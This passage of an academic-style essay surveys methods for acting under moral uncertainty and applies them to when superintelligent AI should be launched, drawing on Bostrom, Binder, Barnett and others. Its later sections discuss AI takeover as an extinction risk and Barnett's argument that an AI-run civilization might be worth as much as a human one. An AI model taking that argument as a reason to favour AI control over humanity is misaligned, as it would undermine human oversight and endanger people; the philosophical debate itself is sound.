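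A simplified calculation treats the dilemma as one choice with equally weighted options and averages the variance over the values of X used in training. With five people on the track, the agent needs about 57 percent credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley without the doomsday button, and about 89 percent with it. The hundred-year delay weakened the person-affecting view in the same way.

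Ecoffet and Lehman considered deleting any option that every theory rejects. But if the agent had even a little credence in a third theory that favored doomsday, the option would have to be restored, and the distortion would return. They also mention counting only the actions the agent actually takes, but leave that to future work. They suspect the problem may have no complete solution, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method short of a dictatorship can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant alternatives. In their conference slides, Lehman and Ecoffet say that variance voting is sensitive to stakes and able to compromise, but that it depends on irrelevant options. Nash voting has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

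A fixed exchange rate avoids this trade-off in one sense, because adding an option to a particular decision cannot change a rate that is already set. A broad rule with a fundamental prior would give the same advice about the trolley with or without the button. But that prior would have to give some weight to decisions that include doomsday options, so options that nobody wants would still affect the advice by permanently reducing utilitarianism's influence on the trolley decision.

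The experiments are small. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, barely tuned the settings, and for unstable runs chose the result that looked most representative to them. The doomsday effect follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on those details.

Later research has mostly taken up other parts of the problem. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) deals with swamping, and *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) deals with utilitarian and contractualist ways to compromise. *Accounting for Context* (2026) covers how the circumstances of a decision should shape an agent's credences in utilitarianism and deontology before any rule combines them. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) divides theories into those that share a unit, those that don't, and those that only rank options. For theories that only rank options, it treats the probabilities its AI models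 assign as rankings, because a probability does not measure choiceworthiness.

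## Objections from stakes, shared units and sequences of choices, 2020 to 2026

An equal-say rule keeps a theory from settling a decision merely because it assigns enormous values. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that this protection is not worth having, because normalization makes the rule ignore stakes that ought to count. He also thinks that maximizing expected choiceworthiness without normalization is much less plausible than competing approaches, because it lets such theories dominate, a problem he calls "fanaticism".

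### Singer and Dudeism

Baker imagines someone with equal credence in two outlooks. One is the philosopher Peter Singer's argument, from a 1972 essay, that well-off people must give up a great deal to help strangers in desperate need. The other is Dudeism, a self-described religion modeled on the hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, which mainly teaches that life is short and complicated, so people should take it easy. Baker thinks this person should devote far more of her time and money to helping others than to bowling and drinking white Russians, but normalization gives both outlooks the same influence over what she does.

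Suppose someone divides her credence between Dudeism and Singer's view, and can spend a free evening either bowling or helping a child. A narrow rule rescales the two views so that the gap in value between these options is the same size on each. The options therefore tie at equal credence, and at 51 percent credence in Dudeism she should go bowling under the rule. This holds whether, on Singer's view, her help would save the child's life or spare the child a stubbed toe.

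Baker finds a similar defect in another remedy for swamping, a utility function that levels off and so in effect caps how much any theory's stakes can count. Suppose the cap is 100 units, and someone has 49 percent credence in a theory with 100,000 units at stake and 51 percent in an opposing theory with 10,000. Without the cap, the formula favors the first theory by 49,000 to 5,100. With it, both theories' stakes count as 100, so the formula favors the second by 51 to 49. A cap at least leaves small stakes unchanged, so it would distinguish the child's life from the stubbed toe. The choice between launching AI now and delaying ten years would depend heavily on the level of the cap. Delaying requires a credence in totalism of about 6 percent if the cap is eight billion lives, and 35 percent if it is one billion.

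Broad versions of equal say do better than the free-evening example suggests. Suppose a person faces ten decisions, nine about how to spend an evening and one about whether to give away her savings. On Singer's view, the savings decision has ten times as much at stake as an evening, while on Dudeism all ten decisions matter equally. The average squared gap between options on Singer's view is (9 × 1 + 100) / 10 = 10.9, so the rule divides that view's numbers by the square root, about 3.3. An evening then counts for 0.3 on Singer's view and the savings count for 3, while every decision counts for 1 on Dudeism. If she gives the two views equal credence, she goes bowling on all nine evenings and gives away her savings.

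That result respects differences in stakes within each theory, but Baker's intuition is that more is at stake on Singer's view in general, evenings included. No rule that equalizes influence over all decisions can accommodate this. The best reply, from *Moral Uncertainty*, is that if two theories cannot be compared, it makes no sense to say that one has higher stakes in general.

But the same book gives a reason to think such comparisons often make sense. In its example, a man called Meursault loses his moral beliefs one at a time. He decides that art has no value, then that other people's welfare gives him no reasons, and finally that even his own happiness doesn't matter. It seems natural to say that less and less is at stake on each view he adopts, until nothing is.

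Equal say has the odd implication that his own happiness gains influence when he stops valuing other things. Suppose he starts with gaps of 12 points in decisions about other people, 4 in decisions about art and 3 in decisions about his own happiness, and faces all three kinds equally often. Broad variance normalization divides his numbers by a figure proportional to √(12² + 4² + 3²) = 13. After he gives up on art and other people, the 13 becomes 3, so his own happiness has more than four times its former influence relative to any rival theory he takes seriously. When he stops valuing his happiness as well, the view's influence drops immediately to zero.

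A broad rule can give large stakes a lot of influence, but only by allowing some swamping. If two-option decisions about extinction have a total weight of *w* in the prior, a theory's rescaled gap between the options can be as large as 2/√*w* standard deviations, which is 200 for a weight of one in 10,000. Totalism would come close to that limit because those decisions would account for nearly all of its variance. A person-affecting view on which all decisions are about equally weighty would have a gap of 2, so totalism would prevail at any credence above about 1 percent. If the weight were one in a million, a credence of 0.1 percent would be enough. How far the broad rule escapes Baker's objection therefore depends on the prior.

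### A unit the two theories may already share

The reply that stakes cannot be compared is least convincing for totalism and person-affecting views. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord restrict variance voting to theories that cannot be compared, and they use almost this pair to show that some theories can be. They compare total utilitarianism with a utilitarianism that counts only people who exist now. It seems obvious to them that, in situations that affect only present people, the differences in choiceworthiness are the same on both theories.

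They work through a similar case about animals, in which one kind of utilitarianism counts only humans and the other counts all sentient creatures, with an animal's life worth half as much as a human's.

| World | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient creatures, after range normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

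Someone who comes to believe that animals matter has not changed her mind about humans, but normalization cuts the value she gives a human life to a fifth of what it was. Equalizing the variance would also reduce it. The effect is far larger in the three-option AI example, where Lockhart's rate is 1.9 million to one. A convert to totalism would have to conclude that saving a living person matters about one two-millionth as much as she used to think, though she has only started counting more people.

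These examples count against equal say as an account of how theories really compare, but they don't rule it out as a procedure that overrides the true comparison. They also fit what Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, calls content-based aggregation, in which the way to compare theories depends on what they claim and on the deeper claims that justify or explain their values. If two theories give the same reason for valuing a living person's welfare, that supports giving it the same value on both.

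The case for a shared unit is strongest for presentism and necessitarianism as Greaves and Ord state them, because these are totalism applied to fewer people. It is weaker for views that rest on a different idea of why people matter. *Moral Uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a woman who believes her family's welfare has extra value because of her relationship to them. She could become impartial by dropping the extra value, or by deciding that she has such a relationship with everyone. The two resulting theories rank all options the same way, but more is at stake on the second, which gives everyone's welfare the extra value.

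Likewise, a person could arrive at a person-affecting view by dropping future people from totalism, or by deciding that living people have claims on us that totalism leaves out. If they have such claims, a living person's life could be worth more than it is on totalism. But it would have to be worth almost two million times as much to match the equal-say rate in the AI example, and few people who accept such claims would value it that highly.

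A defender of equal say might do better to question whether there is any fact about the rate. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, grants for the sake of argument that all theories measure value on one universal scale. There could then be two versions of utilitarianism that agree on every choice, even though everything matters twice as much on one as on the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism do not favor either version, so any division of credence between them seems arbitrary. This weakens the claim that totalism and a person-affecting view must match one to one. But it would apply equally to the animal case, where it is hard to deny that a human life has the same value on both theories.

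Someone could instead accept the shared unit but override it, perhaps because the size of the future is too speculative for a decision about AI to depend on. This is a fair worry about the estimate, but it applies equally to someone who is certain of totalism, and equal say does not help her. It seems better to address doubtful estimates of future lives directly than to rescale the theory that uses them.

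A more modest position is to be unsure whether the theories share a unit. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident that the one-to-one rate is correct and 50 percent confident that she should use the equal-say rate of 1.9 million to one. If she averages the two rates, the result depends on what she holds fixed.

| What she holds fixed | Average value of a life on the other theory | Credence in totalism needed for a ten-year delay over launching now |
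|---|---|---|
| The value of a life on the person-affecting view | About one half | About one in a million |
| The value of a life on totalism | About 930,000 | About one third |

Neither theory gives the decision-maker a reason to hold one value fixed rather than the other, so partial doubt about the shared unit doesn't determine a definite amount of equal say.

### Plans that every theory ranks lower

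Gustafsson's main argument does not depend on comparisons between theories. He had previously defended Gracely's rule of following the most credible theory, which he called My Favourite Theory. In his 2022 paper he rejects it, because it can lead a person to follow a plan that has a lower expected value than another available plan on every theory she finds credible. The same argument applies to the Borda rule and to narrow versions of range and variance normalization. Sepielli had also objected to a dominated course of action, but in his case it arose because new options changed the exchange rate. Gustafsson's case has only two theories and two options in every choice, and the dominated plan results from changes in the person's credences.

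Suppose an official has equal credence in a person-affecting view and totalism. She knows that philosophers have just published a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60 percent, but she doesn't yet know which. Once she finds out, she will have to choose whether to act or decline, and the stakes will depend on which theory the argument favors. Each theory's numbers are in its own units.

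| What the argument favors | Option | Person-affecting view | Totalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person-affecting view | Act | 5 | 1 |
| | Decline | 4 | 4 |
| Totalism | Act | 1 | 5 |
| | Decline | 4 | 4 |

With only two options, narrow variance normalization follows the more credible theory, so she acts in both situations.

Her credences imply that if the person-affecting view is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the argument will favor it. On that view, always acting is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and always declining is worth 4. The figures for totalism are the same by symmetry. She therefore knows before she hears the argument that her rule will lead her to always act, which is worse than always declining whichever theory is true. The same happens for any shift in credence smaller than 25 percentage points.

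The stakes in the first version oddly depend on which theory the argument favors, so Gustafsson gives a second version in which they don't. Suppose that, whatever she learns, the official is equally likely to face either of two decisions, and that declining is worth 6 on both theories in each. One decision is whether to rush the launch of an AI system, which gains 1 point on the person-affecting view and loses 5 on totalism. The other is whether to impose a sacrifice on living people for the sake of the future, which gains 1 point on totalism and loses 5 on the person-affecting view.

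Under a narrow rule, she rushes if the argument has favored the person-affecting view and imposes the sacrifice if it has favored totalism. This plan is worth 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3 on the person-affecting view, and again the same on totalism, whereas always declining is worth 6. The plan does worse because each choice brings a gain on the theory that is ahead and a loss five times as large on the other, and the rule doesn't take those sizes into account.

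One reply is to choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. If the official applies variance normalization to whole plans while her credences are equal, the rule recommends always declining. Gustafsson objects that the exchange rate would then depend on options she can no longer reach. Once she has heard the argument, it is hard to see why it should matter what choice she would have faced if the argument had gone the other way. He objects to Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord's broad rule on similar grounds, finding it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the priors she started with.

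These objections have some force but are not decisive, because Gustafsson's own solution also needs a rate fixed in advance. As in Sepielli's case, the problem disappears when the exchange rate stays the same throughout, and Gustafsson points out that even an arbitrary rate will do. If one point on the person-affecting view equals one point on totalism in the first example, acting scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and declining scores 4, so she declines both times. New arguments could still change her choice, since she would act if her credence in the favored theory rose above 75 percent. Gustafsson concludes that using the formula with arbitrary rates might be the best available approach, unless rationality requires people to be certain of one moral theory. A broad equal-say rule supplies a fixed rate and a reason for choosing it. But the one-to-one rate avoids dominated plans just as well,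 so this argument counts against narrow rules without supporting broad equal say over a shared unit.

Even at a fixed rate, a person can violate the weak Pareto principle if her credences vary with the kind of decision rather than with the evidence. The principle says that if every theory ranks one course of action above another, so should the person. Suppose someone splits her credence between deontology and utilitarianism, with 80 percent in deontology for hospital decisions and 80 percent in utilitarianism for traffic decisions. In the hospital, an act would gain 1 point on deontology and lose 3 on utilitarianism. At a one-to-one rate, this scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so she does it. If the traffic decision is the mirror image, she acts there too, and ends up 2 points worse off on both theories than if she had declined both times. Methods that let credences depend on context, the subject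 of *Accounting for Context*, would need a further safeguard against this.

### A parliament of theories

Some philosophers have proposed sharing influence by bargaining instead of rescaling. The best-known example is Bostrom's moral parliament, which gives each theory seats in proportion to one's credence in it. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Baker counts it among the approaches that avoid fanaticism, because it does not maximize an expected value across theories.

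The voting rule determines what the delegates can trade. If a simple majority settles everything, person-affecting delegates with 60 percent of the seats can win every vote and have no reason to make concessions. If the delegates instead expect a lottery to settle each issue, with each theory's chance of winning equal to its share of the seats, totalist delegates have a 40 percent chance of winning on every issue, which they can trade.

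| Issue | At stake on the person-affecting view | At stake on totalism |
|---|---|---|
| How fast to build AI | 3 | 10 |
| How to spend the health budget | 10 | 1 |

Without a deal, the person-affecting delegates expect 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 points and the totalist delegates expect 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. If the totalists decide the pace of AI and the others decide the health budget, each side gets 10. Both sides gain, and nobody has to compare points on one theory with points on the other.

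The parliament responds to stakes by letting each theory's delegates prevail on the issues where they have relatively more to gain. But when the only question is whether to launch AI now or wait, the delegates have nothing to trade, and a majority vote or a lottery decides the outcome. With several issues, the result still depends on which ones the parliament considers together and on the details of the voting rules.

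### Nash bargaining

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explore a more precise version in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2023). The standard tool is the Nash bargaining solution, which differs from the Nash voting that Ecoffet and Lehman tested. It starts from a fallback, the outcome if bargaining fails. For each option, it raises each theory's gain over the fallback to the power of the credence in that theory, then multiplies the results. It selects the option with the highest product among those where no theory does worse than at the fallback.

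For two theories, the product is:

(gain on T₁)^C(T₁) × (gain on T₂)^C(T₂)

Doubling all of one theory's numbers multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change and the theories need no common unit. How large the future might be doesn't affect the solution either, as long as totalism's gains all grow in the same proportion.

The fallback, however, now matters a great deal. The table shows the method applied at equal credence to the three-option choice about AI, with the parties able to agree on a lottery between options.

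| Fallback | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| Launch now | Launch now |
| Ten-year delay | Ten-year delay |
| Each theory gets its worst option | One-year delay |
| Equal chances of launching now and a ten-year delay | One-year delay with probability 76%, ten-year delay with probability 24% |

If the fallback is to launch now, the person-affecting view loses from any delay, so the two theories cannot agree on one, while if the fallback is a ten-year delay, totalism has nothing to gain from an agreement. It is not obvious which fallback is right for a single person deliberating alone, since there are no actual parties who could abandon the negotiation. If lotteries are not allowed and each theory's fallback is its worst option, launching now and delaying ten years each leave one theory with a gain of zero. A one-year delay then wins at every credence strictly between 0 and 1, so even 1 percent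 credence in totalism would rule out launching now.

Bargaining separately over each decision doesn't avoid Gustafsson's problem either. In his first example, suppose the fallback in each situation is a lottery that follows each theory with a probability equal to the current credence in it. No agreement can improve on the lottery for both theories, so it goes ahead. The resulting plan is worth 3.64 on each theory, still less than the 4 points from always declining. If the delegates bargain once, before anyone hears the new argument, they can agree to decline in both situations and get the 4 points. They would then need a fallback for the whole plan, and a way to hold the person to the agreement after her credences change.

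## What each theory says about delaying AI, 2024 to 2026

To rescale theories or bargain between them, we first need to know how good each option is on each theory. The AI example has so far used rough figures, which count a death at 80 and a death at 20 as equal losses and fix in advance how much a delay improves safety. In February 2026, Bostrom circulated a more detailed estimate of what living people stand to gain and lose. He counts years of life instead of lives, and models the launch risk as falling gradually as safety research continues.

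### The risk that living people should accept

Bostrom begins by comparing an immediate launch with never launching. Without superintelligence, an average living person can expect about 40 more years, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 / 0.0007).

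If x is the launch risk, launching gives each person 1,400 years with probability 1 − x and nothing otherwise. It therefore raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

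### How long to wait

Never launching is not the only alternative to launching now. In Bostrom's timing model, m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The launch risk today is p₀, and safety research shrinks it at a continuous rate r. (If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105.) The expected remaining years of life from launching after t years are:

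E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

t* = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best date is now.

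Under the formula, people should launch once the launch risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), whatever the risk was at the start. Each year of waiting carries a 2.5 percent chance of dying before launch, so waiting makes sense only while research is reducing the risk fast enough to make up for that. The delays below are Bostrom's, and the launch thresholds follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk is 20% today | Delay if risk is 50% today | Delay if risk is 80% today |
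|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves slowly, the best plan in the model is to launch at high risk, because people would die of old age before the launch became much safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. The best plan is then to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32 percent, which gives the average person an expected 774 years of life. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to about 4 percent, but roughly seven in ten people now alive would die in the meantime, and the average would fall to about 410 years.

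### Discounting and a better life after launch

All these figures assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about the far future, and Bostrom also considers someone who discounts future years by 3 percent annually. To them, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years lived now, and an ordinary remaining life of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch is then worth 1.8 times as much as ordinary life instead of 35 times as much. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

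A better quality of life has the opposite effect. The 44 percent rises to 72 percent if life after launch is twice as good, and to 94 percent if it is ten times as good. The optimal delays in Bostrom's tables change accordingly.

| Launch risk today and its yearly fall | No discounting | 3% discount | 3% discount, life twice as good | 3% discount, life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, falling 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | None |
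| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 50%, falling 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 80%, falling 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 2.6 months |

The best delay hardly depends on these assumptions when safety research is fast, but when research is slow and the risk is high, it can be anything from a few months to most of a century, depending on which assumptions are used. A person-affecting view therefore does not always favor speed.

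Most people would also refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, which suggests that each extra year matters less to someone who already has many. Allowing for this lengthens the 6.7-year delay in the table to 8.4 years. Giving extra weight to the worst-off tends to favor an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for better odds.

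### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom thinks a delay is worth more after developers have built a system they could launch than before, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. In one of his scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) arrives in five years, and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year until then. After that, it falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for a few months, then 25 percent for a year, and more slowly later.

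The best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months if the launch risk is 20 percent today, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. The two fast periods end at those points. If people could also shorten the first five years, someone facing a 20 percent risk should skip them, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The same person-affecting view can thus favor both speeding up AI research and delaying the launch.

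This advice depends on several assumptions. Treatments for aging that did not require superintelligence would greatly reduce deaths during a delay, and Bostrom says that confidence in such a breakthrough might justify waiting 50 years. He does not estimate how likely it is, and one reader called this omission a serious gap in a paper that models safety progress so carefully. The gap matters because the short delays in the main tables assume that people keep dying at today's rate.

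Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early to be useful, push development into secret or military programs, or become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance more explosively afterward.

He considers only existing people and considerations that most educated people would not find outlandish, so he leaves out the moral status of digital minds. He had planned to cover the impersonal perspective too, but left it for future work that "might never get done." He told one critic that he was not arguing that the person-affecting stance is correct or endorsing it all things considered, though it might form a caucus in a moral parliament. The figures above are therefore best read as one theory's input to a decision.

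### Is the gamble acceptable even to a person-affecting view?

A launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone gives each person an expected 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they can expect now. One reader compared this to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent live 1,400 years, which gives everyone the same expectation if a lottery picks the survivors. Bostrom's footnote allows this reading, since it lets the launch risk represent the expected fraction of humanity that dies.

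The reader expected most people to find the lottery horrible. But the reader thought the original gamble was even worse for anyone who cares slightly about future generations, because after the lottery the remaining 3 percent of humanity could rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. It ignores how gains and losses are distributed, for example, which some of his later models handle better. He also thought that killing people in a lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. That distinction helps him only a little, because a developer who launches at a 32 percent risk is also exposing everyone to death without asking them.

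The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom centers his criticism in *Full speed ahead!* on consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that the paper he is criticizing does not mention consent. He also thinks most people would reject the gamble at 1 percent risk, let alone 95, because they care about more than their own future well-being. He considers it paternalistic to assume they are confused about what they want.

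Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He fears that readers will take away the advice to hurry, while Bostrom can say that he only calculated what one perspective implies. This complaint is about what Bostrom chose to publish, not about an error in the calculation. But the choice matters, because an impersonal analysis would probably have reached a very different conclusion.

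Bostrom expects preferences based on concern for others to roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while children may want an earlier one for their parents'. This argument does not cover people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. In the discussion below the paper, Bostrom and his critics disagreed about how common that wish is. The critics pointed out that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, and he replied that governments spend far more on amenities for current citizens.

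Another commenter noted that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. Without discounting, the model does imply that everyone in a medieval town should drink an elixir that has a 3 percent chance of giving them 1,400 years of life and otherwise kills them, even if their descendants then never exist. The objection is strong against the undiscounted model but weaker at a 3 percent discount rate, where the elixir would have to work more than half the time to be worth drinking.

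Other readers welcomed the paper because it takes the deaths of living people seriously. One made a stronger form of the complaint about swamping. He argued that if more than 10²³ potential people count in full, everyone alive today counts for almost nothing, and that this is reason enough to reject the moral framework, even if AI were riskier than he believes. Others answered that rapid AI development could also hurt living people, for instance through unemployment or concentrated power. They added that a government that delays a cure fails to help patients but does not harm them as a poisoner does. The formula ignores this distinction and counts deaths from a failed launch the same as deaths from old age. A person-affecting view that condemned killing more strongly than letting die would favor longer delays than Bostrom's does.

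### Why totalism usually favors waiting longer

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" explained why a totalist should usually put safety before speed. But a totalist still has reasons to launch eventually, because waiting leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that superintelligence might help prevent.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these other dangers against the launch risk. In this model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the annual risk of extinction from other causes. If that annual risk is h, and a successful launch would remove it, humanity should launch once the launch risk has fallen to h / (h + r). This is almost the same as the person-affecting formula, with humanity's annual chance of extinction in place of an individual's annual chance of death.

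Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Theory | What a year of waiting costs | Launch when risk reaches | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | 2.5% chance that a living person dies | 19% | 9 years |
| Totalism | 1% chance of extinction from other causes | 9% | 17 years |
| Totalism | 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 38 years |
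| Totalism | One billionth of the future, and no other danger | 1 in 100 million | 169 years |

Totalism favors a longer delay in each case, though how long depends on the other dangers. It can also favor launching immediately. If other causes carried a 1 percent annual chance of extinction and the launch risk were already 5 percent, waiting would make extinction more likely. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who want to survive should take even bigger gambles, so sharing safety techniques might not always reduce the risk of extinction, presumably because it could encourage such actors to launch.

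### Barnett's challenge to the totalist case

These calculations treat a failed launch as the end of everything valuable. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett disputes this in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He compares three moral perspectives and finds that a long delay for safety looks clearly beneficial under only one, which he does not find compelling. Total utilitarianism, which he does find compelling, is one of the other two.

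Barnett later built on this to argue that the standard case for delay rests on non-utilitarian assumptions. That case combines Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed with the claim that delaying AI makes extinction less likely. Barnett thinks Bostrom's argument works for an asteroid, which would leave no civilization at all. But AI systems that killed or overpowered humanity might build their own civilization across many star systems. If they were conscious and their lives went well, a totalist would have to count their welfare as fully as human welfare.

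On this argument, someone who still regards the takeover as the loss of the whole future must be valuing the human species for its own sake. Barnett agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for the people who died, but that concern belongs to a person-affecting view, which also counts the people whom faster medicine would save. He suggests that speeding up AI is better for living people who put the extinction risk below about 15 percent. That threshold is close to the 19 percent that Bostrom's formula gives when risk falls by 10 percent a year.

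Suppose a future run by AI systems would be worth a fraction v of one in which humans survived. Under totalism, a ten-year delay that lowers the launch risk by one percentage point gains 1 percent × (1 − v) of the future's value and loses ten years out of perhaps a billion. The delay is worthwhile unless v is at least 0.999999. Barnett's conclusion therefore requires the AI future to be almost exactly as good as ours, or better.

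If v is above 1, however, totalism counts against delay, and the stakes remain enormous. If the AI-run future were 10 percent better, the same delay would lose 0.1 percent of the future's value, equivalent to 100 trillion lives if the future would otherwise hold Thornley's hundred quadrillion. Barnett's challenge can therefore reverse totalism's verdict, and a totalist who is unsure about AI welfare may not know whether to support or oppose delay.

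Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could justify delay by showing that AI systems would lack consciousness, would cause great suffering, or would care less than humans do about creating welfare. He says advocates of delay rarely provide such evidence, and many of them hold theories of consciousness on which advanced AI probably would be conscious. One critic answered that human values are the only guide we have to what matters and that AI systems will probably not share them. Barnett replied that this assumes the human point of view, which he was questioning.

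Another critic argued for caution because the stakes are vast and the value of AI successors is so uncertain. Barnett thought the same uncertainty could equally support acceleration, since a delay might entrench human values that turn out worse than those AI systems would have had. He also warned against letting a guess held with 51 percent confidence decide so much.

There is still a modest totalist case for delay. People who kept control could later create AI systems with good lives, or even hand power to them, whereas nobody could reverse a takeover. AI successors might also feel nothing. For someone who is 30 percent confident of that, the two futures are equally good in expectation only if a future run by AI successors with feelings would be about 1.4 times as good as ours. A human-run future could also include conscious AI systems, which makes that threshold harder to reach. But these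 reasons are far less certain than the comparison with an asteroid suggests.

Barnett gives substantial weight both to living people and to impartial utilitarianism. He thinks concern for living people strongly supports acceleration, while impartial utilitarianism provides only a weak and uncertain case for delay. He therefore favors acceleration overall, provided that developers take adequate safety measures. He does not use a formal method to combine the two views.

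### A year or two

In early 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, described many dangers of AI in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Haggstrom criticized him for insisting that pushing ahead was the only option, and worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage him. But in September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a slowdown that might gain an extra year or two.

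The table uses Bostrom's timing formula to show what that would mean for living people, assuming that the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and that people do not discount the future.

| Launch risk today | One year's delay: change in expected years of life | One year's delay: fall in launch risk | Two years' delay: change in expected years of life | Two years' delay: fall in launch risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
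| 5% | −25 | 0.5 points | −50 | 1 point |
| 20% | +0.6 | 2 points | −2 | 3.8 points |
| 50% | +52 | 5 points | +94 | 9.5 points |

At a launch risk of 50 percent, the slowdown benefits both living people and the future, so both theories favor it. At 20 percent, the person-affecting view gives little reason to prefer either option, because a change of a year or two is tiny compared with an expected life of 1,120 years. A 3 percent discount rate would tip the balance toward waiting. A totalist who rejects Barnett's argument would consider it extremely valuable to cut the launch risk by two to four percentage points.

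The theories conflict outright when the launch risk is already low. At a 5 percent risk, living people lose about 2 percent of their expected years from a one-year delay, and totalism would still accept that loss to cut extinction risk by half a percentage point, unless other dangers were high. The size of the conflict also depends on whether a slowdown produces the safety research it is meant to allow, and whether developers who ignore it take the lead.

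## What equal-say rules advise about delaying AI

No published work seems to have applied an equal-say rule to the timing of AI. The closest is Bostrom's remark that the person-affecting stance might be one caucus in a moral parliament. He explained that if ethics is complicated, it can help to analyze one element at a time. He did not say which other caucuses the parliament would have, how many seats each would get, or how the members would vote.

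The results below are therefore illustrations, calculated by applying the rules to the figures from Bostrom's timing model. Neither Bostrom nor the rules' defenders have endorsed these results.

### Three launch dates

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year, and a decision-maker can launch now, in ten years or in fifty. Death rates before and after launch are the same as in the model. Totalism ranks the options by the chance that humanity survives the launch, because almost all the welfare at stake comes afterward. (This leaves out other dangers for now.)

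| Option | Expected years of life per living person | Chance that humanity survives the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,120 | 80.0% |
| Ten-year delay | 1,023 | 93.0% |
| Fifty-year delay | 429 | 99.9% |

If a year of life has the same value on both theories, a fifty-year delay is better than a ten-year one at almost any credence in totalism. With the longer delay, eight billion people lose an average of 594 years each, or about 4.8 trillion years in total, but the chance of survival rises by 6.9 percentage points. If the future would hold a hundred quadrillion lives of 70 years each, that increase adds about 480 quadrillion expected years of life, so a credence in totalism of one in 100,000 is enough to favor the longer delay. If the future would hold only 70 trillion such lives, the required credence is still just 1.4 percent.

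Range normalization removes this advantage. On the person-affecting view, the best and worst options differ by 691 years, and the ten-year delay keeps 86 percent of that difference. On totalism, they differ by 19.9 percentage points, and the delay secures 65 percent. The ten-year delay is therefore an attractive compromise over a wide range of credences, whatever the size of the future.

| Rule | Fifty-year delay if credence in the person-affecting view is below | Launch now if it is above |
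|---|---|---|
| Shared scale, a hundred quadrillion future lives | 99.999% | 99.9999% |
| Range normalization | 29% | 82% |
| Variance normalization | 30% | 83% |

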